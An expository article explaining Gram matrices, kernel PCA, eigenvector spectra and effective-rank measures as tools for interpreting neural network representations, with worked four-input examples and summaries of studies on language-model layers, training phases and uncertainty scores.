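# Kernel methods and Gram matrix spectra as tools for understanding what a neural network has learned

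## Gram matrices, kernels and their eigenvectors

Gram matrices and kernels are tools from linear algebra and statistics that describe a collection of objects by how similar each pair is. To find out what a neural network has learned, researchers run a set of inputs (images, words, sentences) through it, score how similar its internal states are for every pair of inputs, and look for the few broad patterns that account for most of the scores. Each pattern is an eigenvector of the table of scores, and its eigenvalue gives its weight. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but the patterns are unlabeled, and some reflect the method or the choice of inputs more than the network.

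The general idea is older than deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, mentions that in 1991 Elman used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Kernel PCA was introduced in 1998.

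### From activations to a table of similarities

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer produces one number for the input, called its activation, so a layer with d neurons turns an input into a vector of d numbers. The vectors for n inputs form the rows of an n-by-d matrix X. These vectors are the *representation* of the inputs at that layer.

A *kernel* is a function k that gives a similarity score for any two inputs and can be written as an inner product, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), for some rule φ that turns inputs into vectors. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 1)·(2, −1) = 4 − 1 = 3. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90°, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle is greater than 90°. The simplest rule takes φ(x) to be the activation vector,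 which gives the linear kernel. Any kernel computed from the activations of one layer is an *activation kernel*. Other kernels use other quantities; the tangent kernel, for example, compares the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters.

The *Gram matrix* K is the n-by-n table of kernel values for all pairs among n inputs. For the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ, where each row of X is the activation vector for one input and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Applying the same rotation to every activation vector leaves this K unchanged. It therefore records the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but not which neuron produced which activation.

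An *eigenvector* of K is a nonzero vector u that K only scales, so that Ku = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Since K has one row for each input, u has one entry for each input. These entries act as scores, and inputs with similar scores are alike in some respect that the kernel measures. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, form the *spectrum*, and the *leading eigenvectors* are those with the largest eigenvalues. If the kernel is positive semidefinite, none of the eigenvalues are negative.

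K is the sum of the terms λuuᵀ, one for each eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, where uuᵀ is the table of products of u's entries. In *Rank Is Not Capacity*, Nakis, Promponas and colleagues (2026) restate the classical theorem that the k terms with the largest eigenvalues sum to the best rank-k approximation to K in squared error. This is a reason to look at the leading eigenvectors first.

### Four inputs and two neurons

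Take a layer with two neurons and four inputs.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 |
| car | −2 | 1 |
| truck | −2 | −1 |

The inner products of the rows give the Gram matrix:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| **dog** | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| **car** | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| **truck** | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

Its eigenvalues are 16, 4, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 16 is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates animals from vehicles by giving cat and dog one score and car and truck the opposite score. As a check, multiplying the cat row by this eigenvector gives 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 8, which is 16 times ½. The eigenvector for 4 is (½, −½, ½, −½), which separates cat and car from dog and truck. A person might interpret this split as size, since cat and car are the smaller members of their pairs, but that is a guess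 because the matrix doesn't identify the property behind the split.

These two patterns account for every entry in the table. The animal–vehicle term adds 4 to the similarity of two inputs of the same kind and subtracts 4 otherwise. The size term adds 1 if the inputs are the same size and subtracts 1 otherwise. Cat and dog are the same kind but differ in size, so their similarity is 4 − 1 = 3. Cat and truck differ in both, so their similarity is −4 − 1 = −5.

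There is a second matrix in the background. XᵀX has a row and a column for each neuron instead of each input, and here it is very simple: 16 and 4 on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the same as the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ. That always happens, and the proof takes one line. If XXᵀu = λu and λ is not zero, multiply both sides by Xᵀ to get XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is uᵀXXᵀu = λ, and dividing by √λ gives a direction of length 1:

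v = Xᵀu / √λ

To turn a list of scores over inputs into a direction in activation space, we add up the inputs' activation vectors, weighting each by its score, and divide by √λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. For the animal–vehicle eigenvector, the weighted sum is (4, 0), and dividing by √16 gives (1, 0), the axis of neuron 1. For the size eigenvector, the sum is (0, 2), and dividing by √4 gives (0, 1), the axis of neuron 2. We can recover the scores from the direction with u = Xv / √λ, so each input's score is proportional to its position along v.

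The equivalence lets one work with whichever matrix is smaller. It also explains the link with ordinary PCA, which takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the neurons. For data with mean zero, that matrix is XᵀX divided by n, so the variances along the two directions here are 4 and 1.

### When eigenvalues tie

If the 2s are shrunk to 1s, cat becomes (1, 1), dog (1, −1), car (−1, 1) and truck (−1, −1). XᵀX then has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, and the spectrum is 4, 4, 0, 0. The animal–vehicle and size patterns are still eigenvectors, but so is any combination of them. Adding the two and rescaling gives (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2, which contrasts cat with truck and puts dog and car at zero. Subtracting them and rescaling gives (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2, which contrasts dog with car. This pair is just as good as the original, and which pair a computer returns depends on details of its algorithm.

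Equal eigenvalues like these are called *degenerate*. Nakis and colleagues state that when the nonzero eigenvalues are all distinct, their eigenvectors are unique apart from order and sign. The sign is always arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that the animals come out positive. When eigenvalues are equal, only the space their eigenvectors span is determined. In the shrunken example, the animal–vehicle pattern still lies in the leading two-dimensional space, but it is no longer the unique first eigenvector.

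Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause much the same problem. Suppose the entries are 1.01 instead of 1, which makes the eigenvalues 4.08 and 4, and suppose a slightly different set of inputs adds a small off-diagonal entry of 0.04 to XᵀX. The leading direction then turns by about 22 degrees. The same change in the original example, with eigenvalues 16 and 4, turns it by a fifth of a degree. Anyone interpreting a single eigenvector should therefore check the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones before looking at the inputs it ranks highest.

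### Centring and kernel PCA

In the example, each neuron's activations average to zero, which is seldom true of real layers. If we add 10 to neuron 1's activation for every input, the animals have 12 there and the vehicles 8. The differences between the inputs don't change, but the leading eigenvalue rises from 16 to 416, and its eigenvector is now about (0.59, 0.59, 0.39, 0.39). This eigenvector mostly reflects the large activation that all four inputs have on neuron 1.

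*Centring* removes this effect by subtracting the mean vector from every input's vector. It can be done using only the Gram matrix, by subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form this is HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus the matrix whose entries are all 1/n. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) shows that centring leaves the distance between every pair of inputs unchanged. In the shifted example, it restores the values 16 and 4. It also gives the constant pattern, the same score for every input, an eigenvalue of 0.

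*Kernel PCA*, introduced by Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, is principal component analysis carried out through the eigenvectors of a Gram matrix. The method computes and centres the Gram matrix, finds its eigenvectors, rescales them so that the corresponding directions have length 1, and projects inputs onto those directions. With the linear kernel, the result is ordinary PCA. Because the method uses φ(x) only through inner products, it also works when φ(x) is too long to write down.

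### What a nonlinear kernel changes

The linear kernel gave no weight to one pattern, (½, −½, −½, ½), which contrasts cat and truck with dog and car. No direction in the plane of the two neurons has cat and truck on one side and dog and car on the other. The two activations still contain this distinction, because their product is 2 for cat and truck and −2 for dog and car.

A kernel can include such products. Squaring the inner product gives k(x, y) = (x·y)², and Schölkopf and colleagues show that for two-dimensional inputs this is the ordinary inner product of the longer vectors (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), whose last coordinate contains the product. In the example, each square has the same value for every input, so centring removes the squares and leaves only the product. The animal–vehicle and size patterns, the only ones the linear kernel picked up, disappear.

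The Gaussian kernel is the other common choice: k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows past the bandwidth σ. These are the eigenvalues of the three patterns in the original four-input example, after centring:

| Kernel | Animals against vehicles | Cat and car against dog and truck | Cat and truck against dog and car |
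|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Squared inner product | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every row describes the same network. At σ = 2 all three patterns have appreciable weight. At σ = 0.5 each input resembles only itself and the eigenvalues are almost all equal, so the eigenvectors are close to arbitrary. At σ = 10 the Gaussian kernel behaves like the linear one: multiplying the row by σ² = 100 gives 15.2, 3.8 and 0.2.

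Alvarez proves that this last behaviour is general for spectra without ties, and works out that Gaussian kernel PCA is close to linear PCA once the bandwidth is well above the largest distance between any two inputs. On 30 public data sets, that largest distance ranged from 1.15 to about 1,800 times the median distance. The spectrum began to converge at roughly the predicted bandwidth, though the eigenvectors beyond the first often converged only at a wider one. If a researcher applies a wide Gaussian kernel to a layer and finds the same patterns as with PCA, the agreement therefore does not confirm those patterns.

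In the original experiments, the extra nonlinear patterns carried real information. Schölkopf and colleagues applied polynomial kernels to the raw pixels of handwritten digit images, not to the activations of a network. They used a Gram matrix over 3,000 images and trained a linear classifier on the components. The classifier misclassified 8.7% of the test images with 256 components from linear PCA, and 5.2% with 256 components from a degree-five kernel. Linear PCA can supply at most one component per pixel, here 256, while a nonlinear kernel can supply up to one per input. With 2,048 nonlinear components, the error fell to 4.0%.

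In another of their experiments, they drew points from three round clusters in the plane and used a narrow Gaussian kernel. The first two components separated the clusters. Components three to five then split the clusters into halves, and components six to eight split them again at right angles. Each cluster was a single Gaussian blob with no internal groups. The later splits came from the way a Gaussian kernel divides any blob once earlier components have captured the larger differences. A neat split far down the list of eigenvectors may therefore come from the kernel rather than from real groups in the data.

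### New inputs, and the choice of the sample

So far an eigenvector gives scores only to the n inputs in the Gram matrix. To score a new input x, compute its kernel value with each of the original inputs and take a weighted sum:

score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with αᵢ = uᵢ / √λ

This equals the projection of φ(x) onto the direction corresponding to u. If the layer in the four-input example responds to "rabbit" with (1.5, 0.5), the linear kernel values with cat, dog, car and truck are 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The weights for the animal–vehicle eigenvector are ⅛, ⅛, −⅛ and −⅛, so rabbit's score is 1.5. Cat and dog score 2 on the same scale, so rabbit falls on the animal side, slightly closer to zero. Dividing the score by √λ again gives 0.375, which is on the scale of the eigenvector's own entries (½ for cat). This step is called the Nyström extension. If the Gram matrix is centred, the new kernel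 values also need centring, using the means of the original inputs.

The formula turns an eigenvector from a list into a function that assigns a number to any input. It builds that function entirely from similarities to the original sample, which limits what the method can detect. Suppose the sample had contained only cat and dog. Neuron 1 has the value 2 for both, so centring removes it, and the only remaining pattern is the difference between cat and dog. That eigenvector would give car exactly the same score as cat. The analysis would therefore miss the distinction between animals and vehicles, even though it is the strongest one the network makes.

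The spectrum also depends on the proportions of different inputs. If 48 of 100 inputs have the activations of cat, 48 those of dog, two those of car and two those of truck, the size pattern has eigenvalue 100 and the animal–vehicle pattern only 61, reversing their earlier order. The tutorial *Laplacian-Based Dimensionality Reduction Including Spectral Clustering, Laplacian Eigenmap, Locality Preserving Projection* (2021) explains that, for large samples, the Gram matrix approximates an operator that averages kernel values over the inputs, weighting each region of input space by the density p(x) of the data there. Changing the density therefore changes the eigenvectors, even if the network stays the same. A property that matters in one input out of a thousand will normally be far down the spectrum, however important it is to the network's behaviour.

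### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

The word *feature* has two meanings in this literature. In interpretability research it usually means a property of inputs that a network tracks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model whose activations encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" when it receives the word "dog". Usage is inconsistent even within interpretability research, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes researchers for applying the word both to the property and to the neuron or direction in the model that represents it.

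In learning theory, by contrast, a feature is a coordinate of the kernel's vector space, one entry of φ(x), such as √2·x₁x₂ above, and it need not mean anything to a person. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) compare the two usages in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. For the theorists they describe, φ(x) is the gradient used to compute the tangent kernel, and "feature learning" means that this kernel changes during training. They call that definition precise but of limited help for interpretation.

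Here *feature* is used in the interpretability sense, to mean a property of inputs that a network represents, written as a function that gives each input a number. An eigenvector extended to new inputs is also such a function, so it is a candidate for a feature, but it may not be one. The eigenvectors in the four-input example matched the two properties because those properties lie along perpendicular directions and differ in strength. The properties in a real layer may not meet either condition.

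A *probe* is a small supervised model trained to predict a labelled property from a layer's representation. It tests whether the property can be decoded from that layer, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated things without it.

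A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate model that reconstructs a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. Training uses no labels and penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients on the active directions.

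## Eigenvalues and the number of dimensions a representation uses

A layer with 4,000 neurons has 4,000 dimensions, but its activation vectors may vary appreciably along only a few dozen of them. The spectrum of the Gram matrix can be used to count these. The simplest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero, which is 2 in the four-input example. In a real network, noise and rounding error make almost every eigenvalue at least slightly positive, so the rank is rarely informative. Researchers instead use an *effective rank*, a count that gives more weight to dimensions with more variance.

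### Four summaries of a spectrum

Most of these measures start by dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ. For centred data, pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. The eigenvalues 16 and 4 give shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

The *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. In the four-input example, it is 20² / (16² + 4²) = 400/272, or about 1.47. You can calculate it without computing eigenvalues by dividing the square of the Gram matrix's diagonal sum by the sum of the squares of all its entries.

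The entropy-based effective rank, usually called *RankMe*, is

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe also equals k for k equal eigenvalues, and it gives 1.65 in the example. The original paper, *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), computed the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the example these are 4 and 2, and they give 1.89. Later authors often use the eigenvalues themselves, so two papers that report RankMe may be reporting different quantities.

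*Matrix-based entropy* of order α covers several of these measures at once:

S_α = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

A larger α gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. As α approaches 1, exp(S_α) becomes RankMe computed from eigenvalues. At α = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as α grows without limit it approaches 1/p₁, which is 1.25 in the example. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies this entropy to Gram matrices from language models. It also states a theorem that the effective rank from singular values never exceeds exp(S₁), but the four-input example contradicts it, with an effective rank of 1.89 and an exp(S₁) of 1.65. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the effective rank is never less than exp(S₁).

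The *power-law decay exponent*, or α-ReQ, measures how steeply the spectrum falls. The i-th eigenvalue is assumed to be roughly proportional to i^(−β), and β is estimated as minus the slope of a straight line fitted to the points (log i, log λᵢ). The literature also calls this exponent α, but it is unrelated to the order of the entropy. The spectrum is flat when β is near 0 and steeper when β is larger. Real spectra follow a power law only partly, and Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, warn that the estimate depends on which part of the spectrum is used for the fit.

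The choice of measure matters much more for a long spectrum than for two eigenvalues. The last column below is for 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to 1/i, a power law with β = 1.

| Measure | Four-input example | 1,000 eigenvalues, λᵢ ∝ 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 1,000 |
| RankMe from singular values | 1.89 | 787 |
| RankMe from eigenvalues | 1.65 | 180 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 34 |
| 1/p₁ | 1.25 | 7.5 |

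So the same layer could use 34 dimensions or 787, depending on how they are counted. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) explains that the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank differ because the first responds to the dominant eigenvalues and the second to the long tail of small ones. The absolute value of an effective rank means little, but effective ranks computed the same way are useful for comparing layers or checkpoints.

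None of these formulas uses the eigenvectors. If the network in the four-input example separated the inputs mainly by size and only weakly by kind, the eigenvalues would still be 16 and 4, so every number in the table would be the same. An effective rank therefore can't show which properties a layer represents.

### Sample size and noise

The number of inputs also affects the result. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is heavily biased when the sample is small. This is partly because n inputs can't span more than n dimensions, and partly because chance makes some directions look more variable than others. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all d dimensions, the true participation ratio is d, but n inputs give about nd/(n + d). If d is 1,000, 100 inputs give about 91,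 and 1,000 inputs give only about 500. Chun and colleagues propose a corrected estimator, and its value did not change with the sample size on activations from a large language model.

Noise raises the estimated number of dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by its average activation vector over several contexts. The noise left in these averages adds roughly the same variance to every direction, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages. Noise that is independent in the two halves then tends to cancel.

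### Entropy across the layers of a language model

A language model computes one activation vector per token at every layer. Skean and colleagues build two kinds of Gram matrix from these vectors. One compares the tokens within a single prompt, and its entropy is the *prompt entropy*. The other compares whole prompts, each represented by the mean of its token vectors.

They first tested how useful each layer is by using its activations as text embeddings in 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), Pythia 410M, a small, openly released model, scored an average of 49.8% with its last layer and 53.3% with its best.

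In the Pythia models, prompt entropy fell in the middle layers and then recovered, and the dip was deeper in larger models. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which sees the whole text at once. Among five image models, only the one that predicts image patches in sequence had a similar dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that the dip comes from autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. They argue that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail, which makes them better for embeddings.

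The link between entropy and performance is suggestive at best. In Pythia 410M, layers with lower entropy tended to score higher, but the model has only a couple of dozen layers, and many of their properties change smoothly with depth. Any property that peaks or dips in the middle of the network would correlate with the scores. The 2024 paper reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama3-8B and accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Mamba2-8B, which has a different architecture, had no such relationship.

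*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a more mundane explanation for the dip, tracing it to a single token. In many language models, a few neurons take very large values on the marker that begins the text, which makes that token's activation vector far longer than the others. Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the participation ratio is 101. If the first vector grows to length 100, the participation ratio drops to 1.02, although the other 100 vectors have not changed. Centring the vectors makes almost no difference to this result.

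Their proof makes this general. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and let a, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the first. The total squared length along the first token's direction is exactly M + aR. The leading eigenvalue is the largest such total for any direction, so

λ₁ ≥ M + aR

When M is much larger than R, one eigenvalue accounts for nearly the whole spectrum and the entropy must be close to zero.

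Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked this in six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The entropy fell at the layers where the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the two changes had a correlation of about −0.9. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to a single layer that abruptly amplifies the first token.

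The outlier may well have a function. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think it helps limit the mixing of information between tokens in the middle layers. A low prompt entropy is not evidence that the words of the prompt have become more alike. Testing that would require recomputing the entropy without the first token.

### Phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) collected the final-layer vector of only the last token, instead of all tokens, in each of 15,000 texts. They did this at many points in the training of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, and computed RankMe and the decay exponent from the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix.

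Training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. During the first steps, while the learning rate was still increasing, the representations collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. RankMe then grew two- to threefold. In the last phase it declined as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the final one. Li and colleagues add that the representations may expand and contract again with more training, and they see hints of this in the later checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B.

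They also measured memorization by comparing the Pythia models' output probabilities with the frequencies of word sequences in the training data. The match improved while the rank was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after that, while the rank was falling. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

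High rank can therefore accompany memorization. A network that gave every training input its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, would have the highest possible effective rank but would treat no two inputs as similar. Meaningless variety in the input also raises such measures. When Skean and colleagues replaced words in prompts with random tokens, prompt entropy rose, especially in the early layers of Pythia 410M.

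It is less clear that the phases mark a switch from memorizing to generalizing. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and many things change together over a training run. The phases may have a simpler cause. When Li and colleagues trained a toy linear model with the loss function that language models use, the full sequence appeared if some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. The model separated the common classes first, which expanded the representation. It then had to fit the rare classes into directions already in use, and because the strongest directions grew fastest, the effective rank fell. Removing either condition eliminated this final fall. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the number of neurons in a layer.

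### Post-training changes activations more than weight spectra

Li and colleagues followed Tülu-3.1-8B, a version of Llama, through three stages of training after pretraining. RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and rose again during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues connect the lower rank with less varied answers, though the evidence comes from one sequence of training stages.

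Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found that post-training barely changes the singular values of a network's weights, the fixed matrices that transform activations. This result is about weights, not activations, so it only appears to contradict the previous finding. They compared weight matrices before and after post-training in 12 series of models. The cosine similarity between the two lists of singular values exceeded 0.9999 in every case, even though behaviour often changed a great deal.

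That figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of positive numbers sorted from largest to smallest tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. Qi and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the part of each weight update that rescales the original singular directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the model, the altered model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points.

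The two findings are compatible. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and a weight matrix has singular values 2 and 1. If the matrix doubles the first axis, the output variances are 16 and 1, and the participation ratio of the activations is 1.12. If it doubles the second axis, both output variances are 4 and the participation ratio is 2. The singular values are the same in both cases because they don't depend on which input directions the matrix amplifies. Studies that monitor only the spectra of weights can therefore miss most of what post-training does.

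### Whether a higher rank is better

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for choosing between image models without labelled data. They trained 110 models with five methods of self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. Among models trained with the same method, those with higher-rank outputs generally did better when a simple classifier used their representations. Garrido and colleagues described high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advised against using it to compare models trained with different methods.

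Later evidence supports that caution. Arputharaj and colleagues tested 260 image models on six data sets. The rank correlation between RankMe and the accuracy of a linear classifier ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, and the decay exponent correlated significantly with accuracy on almost none of the data sets. After dividing RankMe by the number of dimensions in the layer, the researchers found that its correlation with accuracy was indistinguishable from zero on five data sets and −0.55 on the sixth. Much of RankMe's apparent success across models may therefore come from differences in layer width. The researchers consider such measures insufficient on their own. The best predictor in their comparison was an estimate of dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, and lower estimates went with higher accuracy.

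In language models, a lower rank can also go with better performance. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of text and found that RankMe rose and then fell, as Li and colleagues had seen. It also trained a second copy on formal logic derivations before the text. This copy ended with a lower effective rank but averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, against 77.3% for the first model. It also kept its accuracy better when weights were removed.

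A model can need the low-variance directions of a representation even when its effective rank is low. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 97.0% to 15.5%, while removing only those ten left it at 96.6%. Effective rank weights directions by variance, which is evidently a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

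The evidence on weights is similarly mixed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines the matrix that converts the final activations into scores for each possible next token, using 108 small models with different sizes and training settings. It describes the effective rank of this matrix as "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

### Spectra as training diagnostics

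Spectra are more clearly useful for answering narrow questions. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) asked whether the spectrum early in training can predict how efficiently a run will learn. They trained language models with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each parameter update) and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Runs that reached the same loss had systematically different activation spectra, so models with equal loss can have different representations.

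They then fitted the decay exponent to part of the tail early in training, using eigenvalues 100 to 200 for 12-layer models and later eigenvalues for deeper ones. A steeper tail predicted that a run would need more text to reach the target loss. Within each model design, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the early exponents put the batch sizes in exactly the right order.

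These correlations are high partly because each is calculated from only a handful of runs. The 36-layer experiments used four batch sizes, and four items fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the results were consistent across many designs, and runs that differed only in their random seed had spectra much closer to each other than to those of other batch sizes. However, in the 36-layer models, only the deepest layer tested worked well, while the early and middle layers gave correlations that were weak or inconsistent in sign. The method can help someone choose a batch size before starting a full run, but it doesn't show what the model has learned by that point.

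### Gram matrix entropy as a signal of uncertainty

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, compute the same kind of number for a single answer, using a Gram matrix built from the activation vectors of the answer's tokens. They hypothesize that these vectors stay within a few directions when the model recalls a fact it has learned well, and spread over more directions when it is making something up. They aim to catch answers that are wrong even though the model assigned a high probability to every word.

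They use the entropy of order 2, the logarithm of the participation ratio, because it can be computed quickly from the matrix entries. They normalize it for the length of the answer and average it over the layers to get a number S between 0 and 1. The final score is a conventional measure of uncertainty about individual tokens multiplied by 1 + S, so the spectrum can at most double that measure.

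The researchers tested this on three models and six benchmarks using AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Against two other methods, the combined score was best or tied for best in 13 of 18 cases. Its average AUROC was 0.676, only slightly above the 0.655 from averaging the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. It ranged from 0.834 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA to 0.358, worse than guessing, for Gemma3-12B on long-form answers.

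An answer can cover many directions without being uncertain. For example, a correct list of five unrelated cities might cover more directions than a confused paragraph about one of them. The main results don't include a score for the Gram matrix entropy alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the small improvement comes from the spectrum and how much from the measure of token uncertainty it is multiplied by.

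## How much of a task lies in the leading eigenvectors

An effective rank counts directions without showing what they represent. If the inputs have labels, such as the digit in each image, researchers can also measure how much of the labelling each eigenvector accounts for. When a few leading eigenvectors account for nearly all of it, the task is simple for that representation, because a linear model with a few input variables can solve it.

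### Projecting labels onto eigenvectors

Let Y be a vector with one label per input, for example 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The eigenvectors, which also have one entry per input, are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so Y is a weighted sum of them:

Y = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₙuₙ, with zᵢ = uᵢᵀY

Dividing the squared weight zᵢ² by the squared length of Y gives the share of the label's *power* in eigenvector i. The shares add up to 1.

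In the four-input example, the "animal" label is (1, 1, −1, −1), which is exactly twice the first eigenvector, so all its power is there. The label "is a cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0), or (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) after centring. It has a weight of ½ on each of three patterns, and so a third of its power in each:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue (linear kernel) | Share of "animal" | Share of "is a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against vehicles | 16 | 1 | ⅓ |
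| Cat and car against dog and truck | 4 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Cat and truck against dog and car | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |

The last pattern has an eigenvalue of zero, so the linear kernel cannot express the third of the "is a cat" label that lies along it. The best fit from the other two patterns is (½, 0, 0, −½).

A linear classifier can still find the cat, because any threshold between 0 and ½ separates its higher score in this fit from the other three. The missing third matters for reproducing the label's values, as in regression with squared error, but it does not reduce classification accuracy here. Researchers have used both squared error and classification error, so their curves are not directly comparable.

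### Signal in a few components, noise in all of them

Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, split the label vector into Y = G + N. G contains the expected label for each input, and N is random noise such as labelling mistakes. They proved that if the kernel matches the task, the weights of G shrink at least as fast as the eigenvalues, apart from a small error:

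|uᵢᵀG| / √n ≤ C·lᵢ + E

Here lᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the Gram matrix divided by n, C is a constant and E is the error term.

The kernel "matches" the task if the function to be learned equals Th for some function h with a finite average square. Here T is the averaging operator that the Gram matrix approximates for large samples, and the value of Th at x is the average of k(x, x′)h(x′) over all inputs x′. T multiplies the part of h along each eigenfunction by the corresponding eigenvalue, so Th has only small components along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. The harder part of the proof shows that nearly the same holds for a finite sample. The condition can fail. For example, if the kernel is continuous, Th can't equal a function with a jump.

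The bound is an upper limit, so it rules out a large signal far down the spectrum, but a leading eigenvector may be unrelated to the labels, as the size pattern is to "animal".

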